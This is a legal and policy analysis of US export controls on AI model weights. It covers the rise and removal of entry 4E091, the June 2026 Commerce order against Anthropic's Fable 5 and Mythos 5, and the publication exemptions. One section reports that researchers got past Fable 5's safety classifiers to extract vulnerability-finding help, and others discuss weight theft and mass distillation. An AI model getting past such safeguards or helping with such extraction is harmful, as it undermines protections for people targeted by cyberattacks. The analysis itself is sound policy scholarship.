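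Tests for specific dangers are better targeted but harder to write into law. An exporter needs the result before it sends the file, and a low score may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions or gave the model too few tools. A developer that wants to avoid a licence has a reason to test less thoroughly. The recipient can also train the model further after export, adding an ability that the test correctly found missing.

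The most workable design would probably combine the two measures. Developers would have to have a model tested if its training exceeded a fairly low count of operations, perhaps 10^25, and the test results would determine whether the weights needed a licence. The government would then no longer have to rely on the count to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The count would still miss small specialised models, for which the type of training data might be a better trigger. The government would also need enough skilled testers to avoid delaying ordinary exports for months.

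A simpler alternative is for BIS to name individual models, as the Commerce Department did in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. A letter needs no general threshold, but other developers can't tell from it whether their own models will be named next.

### Suspension in May 2025

The Commerce Department's under secretary for export controls, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department announced this in a press release on 13 May 2025 and promised to rescind the rule formally later. Kharon, a risk-analysis company, quotes the department as saying that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

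The suspension left an older licence requirement for chips in place. In guidance from May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) explained that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Model weights had no earlier entry, so when BIS stopped enforcing 4E091, it stopped enforcing the only listing made specifically for them.

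The entry stayed in the regulations, so a developer that exported weights without a licence after 15 May 2025 was breaking a rule that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions for compliance".

BIS took a long time to decide what to do with the rule. A spring 2025 regulatory agenda entry described a plan to rescind "portions" of it and replace them with a "more streamlined framework", which left open whether the control on weights would remain. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

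### The Government Accountability Office's opinion

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. The question mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

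The Commerce Department argued that the press release only announced the start of a longer process and informed the public how officials would use their discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, accepted this argument only for the planned rescission, which was not yet final and so left Congress nothing to review. The instruction not to enforce was final, rather than a draft or a request for comments, and applied to everyone the rule covered. GAO concluded that the instruction was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

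The hardest point was whether the instruction only concerned the agency's internal procedure, which the Act exempts if it doesn't substantially affect outsiders. When the Education Department temporarily stopped penalising people who missed student-loan payments, GAO had treated that as procedure, because the borrowers still owed the money and interest kept growing. But when the credit union regulator ended a duty to report income from overdraft fees, GAO had decided that this changed the credit unions' obligations. It treated the instruction on the AI Diffusion Rule the same way as the credit union case, because Commerce was acting as if the licence requirements no longer existed.

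GAO had good grounds for this, some of which came from Commerce. The department had told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was an internal matter. The decision mattered in practice because it found that Commerce had set the rule aside without giving Congress the required chance to object. It neither ordered Commerce to enforce the rule nor considered whether controlling weights was a good idea.

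### Removal in November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 dealt mainly with remote access to chips. It also deleted 4E091 and most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a few parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and worldwide US jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the deletion as a formality that completed what it had announced in May 2025. Neither the rule's summary nor the bureau's accompanying press release gives a reason for dropping weights in particular. The department gave reasons only for abandoning the 2025 rule as a whole. In the May 2025 press release, it called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the rule would have severely harmed industry and American interests. It also said its actions would keep the United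 States at the forefront of AI.

These arguments concern the burden on chip sales and the insult to allies. They are reasonable complaints about a rule that gave Poland a lower status than Spain, but BIS could have addressed them by enlarging the trusted list while keeping entry 4E091. The evidence that the threshold missed leading models would have been a stronger reason to delete the entry, or at least to rewrite it.

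BIS could list weights again without waiting for Congress. It created 4E091 under ECRA as an interim final rule, which let it act before inviting comments, and a future administration could do the same. The Remote Access Security Act would not restore the entry, because it covers access to items over a network and leaves the contents of the control list to BIS. A new entry might face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections either way.

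### Theft

A licence requirement controls exports by people who apply for licences. Someone who steals a model's weights and sends them abroad has exported them illegally, but the requirement is unlikely to deter a thief who is willing to break into an AI company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave theft as one of the main reasons for the entry. It argued that every copy stored outside the United States raises the risk, even in an allied country and with a trusted company. A licence rule can limit the number of places that hold a copy and make good security a condition of each export. For example, if the storage facility limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days instead of a couple of hours, which gives security staff much more time to notice.

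But these conditions applied only to weights that left the country. A developer that kept its only copy in Virginia had nothing to license, so 4E091 imposed no security duty on it. This is a large gap, because the original copy is at least as attractive to a foreign intelligence service as the one in Frankfurt. The exemption for permanent employees also meant that many people could open the weights legally, and any of them might be bribed or threatened. To protect the original, a government would have to regulate security at AI companies whether or not they export anything.

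Export controls can help only a little after model weights are stolen. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Developers also lose control of stolen weights, and the obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips needed to run them. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a one-terabyte model, while training it takes thousands. Chip controls could stop a thief from offering the model to millions of users, but they would hardly stop a small team from using it to plan cyberattacks.

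### Training abroad

A company can also avoid exporting weights by producing them in the country where it wants to use them. The AI Diffusion Rule's claim over foreign-made weights only partly addressed this. A Brazilian company that trained a model in São Paulo on American chips would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, but it could have used them in Brazil without exporting anything.

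The limits on chips were supposed to prevent the training itself. Each year, a buyer outside the trusted places and the embargoed countries could receive chips with a total processing performance of 26,900,000 without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, a typical rate for large training runs, these chips would take about 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations.

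Larger purchases counted towards a national allowance of 790,000,000 for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single company that obtained all of them could have reached 10^26 operations in about two months. Companies that passed a security review could have obtained up to about 320,000 H100s each per country by 2027. BIS set that ceiling to keep them about 12 months behind the largest American clusters. The chip limits would therefore have delayed foreign developers in these countries but not kept them below the threshold for weights.

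Since November 2026 BIS has relied on chip controls alone. The new rule lets a foreign data centre rent about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. At the same 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. This limits large training runs much more tightly than the old national allowances did, though better algorithms weaken the limit as they weakened 4E091. The limit also does not cover companies that train on chips made without American technology, and BIS no longer claims authority over weights produced in foreign data centres.

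## Can export law restrict use of a model whose weights stay at home?

The AI Diffusion Rule restricted who could receive a model's weights but left foreign customers free to use the model through a website or app. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted use as well, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, even though the weights never left the company's servers. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it, so it remains unsettled whether an AI company exports anything by letting a foreign person use its model.

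### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

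Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the export control letter when that failed.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department usually sends these letters about specific customers, such as Chinese chip buyers. Lutnick's letter covered exports and transfers of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026),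 a repost of a Bloomberg report. The letter applied immediately, even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Within hours Anthropic had turned both models off for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston is a foreign person under US export law. A Chinese citizen with a green card is not, so the company would have had to check passports and residence permits as well as locations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Even so, Anthropic faced penalties for every foreign user it missed, which gave it a strong reason to shut both models down for everyone.

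### What the government feared and what Anthropic found

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was more specific. By Rozenshtein's summary, he said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

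Separately, US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This is a much more ordinary export control problem than the bypass, and a letter about that one partner would have dealt with it.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable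 models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have produced. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding does not by itself contradict the government's account, because even very strong safeguards can have a gap.

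Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it objected that a finding this narrow, if applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new releases.

### How the department lifted the restrictions

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

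The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to use it but could legally use the version with fewer safeguards. The department may have been restoring access to trusted users first, but the distinction made little sense for Anthropic's own staff.

The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department based its decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on releasing current and future models. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic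 broke these promises or circumstances changed.

### The two legal grounds

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two provisions. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A new AI model easily counts as "emerging", but it is harder to classify as "technology", which in export law means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any such item. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but that wording dates from at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

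On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. Their letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice steps that they said section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. It also asked what technical evaluations the decision was based on and whether other public models had the same abilities.

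Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His explanation describes BIS's usual procedure for such letters, but it does not settle the House members' point, because a letter that relies on section 4817 may have to meet that section's own conditions.

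The other ground is section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Because this rule covers any item subject to the EAR, BIS would have to show that a model is an item, but not that it is technology.

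Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it says the extension to every foreign person, regardless of country or use, is unprecedented. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

The department could reply that a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, since a Russian officer can open an account with a Brazilian address. Diversion does usually pass through third countries, but the same officer could use a stolen American account, so a rule based on nationality would not stop the evasion either. Accepting the argument would also turn almost any military-intelligence control into a worldwide one, which is hard to reconcile with a regulation that names particular countries.

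### Does answering a question export the model?

Both grounds apply only to an export, a re-export or a transfer. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control, and the legal argument is different for each:

| What is treated as the export | Who needs a licence to receive it | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can open the file | Ordinary users never receive them |
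| Particular answers | Foreign users whose answers contain controlled technology | Most answers contain none |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has not treated use of hosted software as an export |

Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Such a control would not have affected customers, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the target as "mere usage".

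A foreign user inside the United States receives a controlled export only through a "release", which means an act that reveals technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that an ordinary query reveals neither. The user types a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. If the essay is right, the department had no power to restrict foreign users in the United States, even if the model was a controlled item.

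For users abroad, the test is whether the company sends the item out of the country. When a customer in Toronto uses Anthropic's model, Anthropic sends an answer, not the weights. Similarly, an American engineer who read a controlled formula to that customer over the phone might export the formula, but not everything else the engineer knows.

BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software support this reading. So does the House's passage of the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs new authority. The House vote is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and the Senate had not passed this one.

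The best case for the government starts from the fact that people want a model for what it can do, and a remote user gets nearly all of that. As Reddie writes, what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". An intelligence officer who wants help breaking into a power company can get it remotely, without a copy of the model's one-terabyte weights file.

This is a persuasive argument for a new law but a strained reading of the existing one, because the EAR control items and the release of information about them. The June shutdown also demonstrated a practical difference between access and possession. Anthropic cut off every foreign user within hours. If it had exported the weights, neither the company nor the department could have retrieved them.

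### Can enough answers amount to the model?

The government could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The resulting model usually has different weights and perhaps a different architecture, but it can have many of the original's abilities. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way, so the department could quote the company in support of its case.

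The Harvard Law Review essay argues, by analogy to ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a release of the model. A skilled programmer can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The essay reasons that showing someone object code is therefore not a release of source code, and that the same should hold for a chatbot's answers.

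The analogy works for foreign users in the United States but is less useful for those abroad, since e-mailing object code to another country is an ordinary export. It also understates what distillation can achieve, because reverse engineering explains software a programmer already has, whereas distillation can give a laboratory a working model it lacked.

A better objection is that distillation takes far more answers than a normal customer requests. Suppose a useful imitation requires a million answers. A customer who asks 20 questions a day would take about 137 years to collect them, while a laboratory operating 5,000 accounts, each at the same rate, would take ten days. At about three kilobytes an answer, the laboratory would have three gigabytes of text, which is a tiny fraction of the size of the weights but possibly enough to train on.

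The risk therefore comes from quantity, as it does with bulk personal data, so a licence requirement could apply above a certain number of answers per customer or group of linked accounts. Such a threshold would exempt the student in Boston. The requirement would still need a legal basis, because a million answers are controlled technology only if they are "required" for a listed item, and a general-purpose chatbot trained on them would not normally be one. Distillation was also not the concern Lutnick gave in his letter.

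### Can a single answer be controlled?

Rozenshtein suggests that export law could also apply to the model's answers, some of which may be technology even if the model is not. If the model correctly explains to a foreign user how to build a controlled piece of equipment, the company has plainly sent that answer to the user, so nobody has to decide whether access to the model is a release.

This argument fits the government's worry about cyberattacks fairly well. A detailed answer on how to write spyware could fall within entry 4E001.c, which covers technology for developing intrusion software, but the same entry exempts vulnerability disclosure. If a German company used Fable 5 to find flaws in its own program so that it could fix them, the exemption would probably cover the answer. The United States also lets companies send much of this technology to most destinations under a licence exception.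 An order based on the model's answers would have been far narrower than the one Anthropic received.

The Harvard Law Review essay also points out that Lutnick referred neither to individual answers nor to the controlled items they might help someone build. It adds that future answers do not exist yet, so access to the model gives only "potential access" to them. This second objection is weaker, because companies apply for technology licences before their engineers have explained anything. The department can reasonably require a licence for controlled information that a model is likely to produce, but it would first have to identify that information.

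Rozenshtein says that whether a complete ban could be justified on this basis depends on how well the company's filters work. If they reliably block controlled answers, the company can serve foreign users without exporting any, but if anyone can get past them, the department has an argument for closing the whole service until the company repairs them. In June the two sides disagreed about how well the filters worked, and their solution included a better filter. An initial order requiring a better filter by a deadline would have matched the legal theory more closely than a ban based on nationality.

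Sanctions law would probably not have worked better than export law, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, although the Treasury already uses it to prohibit certain cloud services to Russia. The statute behind most sanctions protects informational materials, and the existing emergency order on communications technology mainly concerns imports. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

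### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only court challenge that the Harvard Law Review essay and Mayer Brown describe came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to set the order aside and signalled it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was integral to building and running its platform, and that the order went beyond ECRA. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

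The department lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of the company's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The dismissal shows how hard it is to get a ruling on this kind of order, but not who would have won. The government can impose a licence requirement in an afternoon and withdraw it before a judge has read the arguments. The developer has the strongest interest in a ruling, but it may prefer to negotiate. Anthropic needed the department's approval to reopen its service, and got it in less than three weeks.

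### From a single letter to a general practice

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) places this release alongside the Anthropic case. The cases differed legally in that OpenAI described its limited release as a short-term step taken at the government's request. In both cases, though, officials influenced which customers could use a new model, and other developers had no published rule from which to learn what to expect.

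An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can show a model to the government up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that ignored this system. A developer that might lose every customer overnight has good reason to take part, even if it thinks it would win in court. The incentive the June letters created may outlast their effect on Fable 5.

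BIS could replace such letters with a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that have no entry yet. BIS would have to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so every developer could check its own models. This would largely settle whether the models are controlled items, but not whether using one is an export.

According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 instead controls what advanced chips are used for and doesn't declare the use of a hosted model to be an export. The rule also deleted the 2025 entry, so at the start of December BIS had no entry specifically for the weights of a leading model, but it had not given up the power it claimed in June over the people who use such a model.

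## What do the exemptions for published information leave out of reach?

The American and European export control systems both exclude software and technology that is already public. Whether a file qualifies depends on how it is distributed, regardless of how dangerous it is. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreign customer query Claude Fable 5, but US export law would probably have stopped applying to the model's weights if the company had posted them online for anyone to copy.

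### What counts as publication

The American exclusion is section 734.7 of the EAR, set out in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified software or technology is "published", and therefore outside the regulations, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A file qualifies if it is posted on a public website, placed in an open library, handed out at a conference that anyone interested can attend, or sold by subscription to any individual who wants it. Charging for the file therefore doesn't disqualify it, but limiting who may buy it or pass it on can. Copyright doesn't count as such a limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

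Suppose a security firm in Boston has written a program that delivers exploits and matches entry 4D004. If the firm e-mails it to one client in Brazil, it is exporting a controlled item and needs a licence or a licence exception. If it posts the program on a public code-sharing site, it needs no licence or exception, even though people in Brazil, Iran and everywhere else can download it. The firm can then e-mail the file to the client too, because the program itself is now outside the regulations.

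This result troubled some commenters on the 2016 rule. One called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the posting brief. Another pointed out that a company could apparently free controlled technology from the regulations by publishing it. BIS confirmed that published items are not subject to the EAR. Under earlier official guidance in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

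It makes sense to exempt a file that has been public for a year, because requiring a licence can no longer keep it secret. That doesn't justify letting a firm publish the file in the first place. The freedom to publish rests more on concern for science and free speech. Section 734.7 even covers some material before publication, including manuscripts, algorithms and computer-readable datasets that an author sends to a journal's editors or reviewers, if the author intends to make them public.

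The Wassenaar and EU lists use the phrase "in the public domain" for almost the same idea. Their General Software Note, quoted in Privacy International's *Open-source software*, exempts public-domain software from control. It also exempts software sold from stock to the general public, by shop, post, telephone or internet, if the buyer can install it without much help. This retail exemption doesn't apply to information-security software, so a listed phone-forensics program stays controlled even if a company sells it online. New America's *Export Controls and Open Source Software* says the public-domain exemption excludes cryptography too, but in the wording Privacy International quotes, the restriction applies only to other parts of the note.

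European practice is stricter about timing. HEECA's *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), guidance for British universities, warns that intending to publish technology does not put it in the public domain, and that sending it abroad before publication may break the law. A researcher in Manchester who e-mails a controlled manuscript to a journal in Boston therefore takes a risk that a researcher in Boston submitting to a Manchester journal does not. In the EU, making a file available online to people abroad is an export, so a strict authority could argue that the first upload needs a licence and that the exemption begins only afterwards.

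The American exclusion is also broader in that it removes an item from the EAR altogether, so the government can't use an is-informed letter to require a license for it either. The European notes are part of the control list, and it is less clear whether they limit the catch-all controls on unlisted products.

### Open-weight models

If weights count as software or technology, a developer publishes them by letting anyone download and redistribute them, but not if it approves each applicant and forbids redistribution. Many releases fall between these two cases. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. A licence can ban certain uses, such as weapons work, without restricting dissemination. Forbidding users to share the file might restrict it, although the developer could argue that it is only enforcing its copyright.

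The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a plausible defence because its exclusion covers widely disseminated software. This defence looks weak because the section's subscription example concerns information that subscribers receive, and Anthropic's subscribers received answers but never the model.

BIS could restrict the first publication of weights by amending its own regulation, which already has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the EAR after publication. So do certain files for making guns, if someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The gun exception is the closer precedent, since people also load weights files into a machine and rarely read them. A third exception could require developers to get a licence before posting the weights of models with specified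 dangerous abilities. BIS chose not to do this in 2025 and left open-weight models out of entry 4E091, judging that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being.

A licence requirement would have to apply before the upload. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. Even if the developer deletes the original, other people's copies probably remain "published" in law, because the test is whether the file "has been made available".

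Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt fine-tuned versions of it. The contractor from an earlier example trains a general-purpose model on intercepted chats and sells it to police forces. If that model was open-weight, the original weights are outside the regulations, but the modified ones are not, because nobody has published them. If the modified model matches entry 5D001.e, the contractor needs a licence to sell it abroad. Sending only the differences between the two sets of weights wouldn't avoid this, since those are unpublished too. Publishing the new weights would, but it would also mean giving the product away. The exclusion is therefore of little use to most surveillance companies, which make their money from tools their competitors can't copy.

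Stolen weights are a harder case. In 2016, a commenter noted that the definition of "published" didn't address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws. On a literal reading of the definition, a thief who posted a closed model's weights on a public website would remove them from the export regulations for everyone else, but could still be prosecuted for the theft.

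### Strong open models from China

A US licence requirement can't stop Moonshot from publishing a model in Beijing, so it can deny a foreign buyer only the advantage that the best closed American model has over the best model anyone can download. Measurements made in 2026 put that advantage at roughly three to eight months.

The shortest and most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares scores on a general index of ability. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best publicly released closed model scored 368. The lag has not declined steadily. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3. These figures exclude models that companies keep for internal use, so the gap to the strongest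 existing models is greater.

Government testers have found longer gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that Chinese model similar overall to an OpenAI model released six months earlier. For cyberattack skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for a later model, GLM-5.3.

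A model only a few months behind the leading ones can be much less dangerous. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The leading closed models turned an average of about 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker wanted, while Kimi K3 did this with none. Kimi K3 did better on a simulated company network, where it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. That attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the network had no active defenders.

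These results support controls on the strongest closed weights, at least for a while. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. An August 2026 article in Just Security also accepts that export controls may provide time, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere can adapt open models.

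The case for restricting American open-weight models is much weaker. By Raschka's measure, the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier and 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a foreign user who couldn't get Ergo could download something better from China. The exception is an American open model that leads in a dangerous specialism, such as designing pathogens, which a general index might not reveal. Many users have already switched to Chinese models. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That share may overstate their use elsewhere, since large companies often buy directly from a developer.

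Tech Policy Press reports that some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models, in retaliation for the alleged copying of American models through distillation. Export controls are the wrong tool, because keeping Chinese models off American computers would take a rule on imports or use. Companies still objected. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Nvidia wanted regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that open models spread the benefits of AI and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. According to Tech Policy Press, the campaign "overshot its mark" because it also helped keep open-weight models out of the government's AI risk review.

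### Personal data that is already available

Most personal data doesn't need the exclusion, because it isn't technology in the first place. The 2016 rule added a note to the EAR confirming that information which is not "technology" is outside the regulations. Publication would matter only if a new law made datasets a controlled item. A drafter might be tempted to copy section 734.7 into that law, with these results:

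| Data | In what sense is it available? | Published under the 734.7 test? |
|---|---|---|
| Public records, such as a property register | Anyone can consult it | Yes, if people may pass it on |
| Scraped profiles | Each page is public; the compiled file may not be | The pages, yes; the file is open to argument |
| Leaked database | Anyone who finds it can copy it | Unsettled |
| Data on open sale | Anyone who pays can have it | Yes, if the seller accepts every buyer and allows resale |

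The test suits personal data badly. Suppose a company scrapes two million public profiles, matches them by photograph and employer, and sells a foreign intelligence service a list of people who seem to work at weapons laboratories. The company could argue that it has exported only published facts. That argument is often good for ordinary technology, since an engineer could find everything in a folder of published articles about lasers at a library. With personal data, the harm comes largely from the matches, which nobody has published.

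The test gives an even stranger result for data brokers. A careful broker that vets its customers and forbids resale would need a licence because it has not published its data, while a reckless one that sells to anybody on any terms has arguably published its data and would need none. The Data Security Program avoids this by exempting only data that is lawfully and widely available to the public. "Lawfully" excludes leaked data, and "widely" makes it harder to claim the exemption for data posted on an obscure website.

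### Code, weights and data as speech

BIS can rewrite section 734.7, but the First Amendment limits how far the US government may restrict speech. The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, and the State Department refused permission for both. A district court ruled for him, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code's ability to run on a computer did not remove its protection. The court expressly left object code out of its ruling.

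*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, which ended before the full court ruled (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 decision by another appeals court, remains good law. The court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export controls.

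After the June 2026 order, EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did. It said export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication of open models. Publishing weights also has scientific value, because researchers study them to learn how models work.

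Rozenshtein replies that the encryption cases protected source code because people read it. He argues that weights resemble object code, since even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading billions of numbers. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger* that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make a padlock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach the same conclusion and class sharing weights as conduct.

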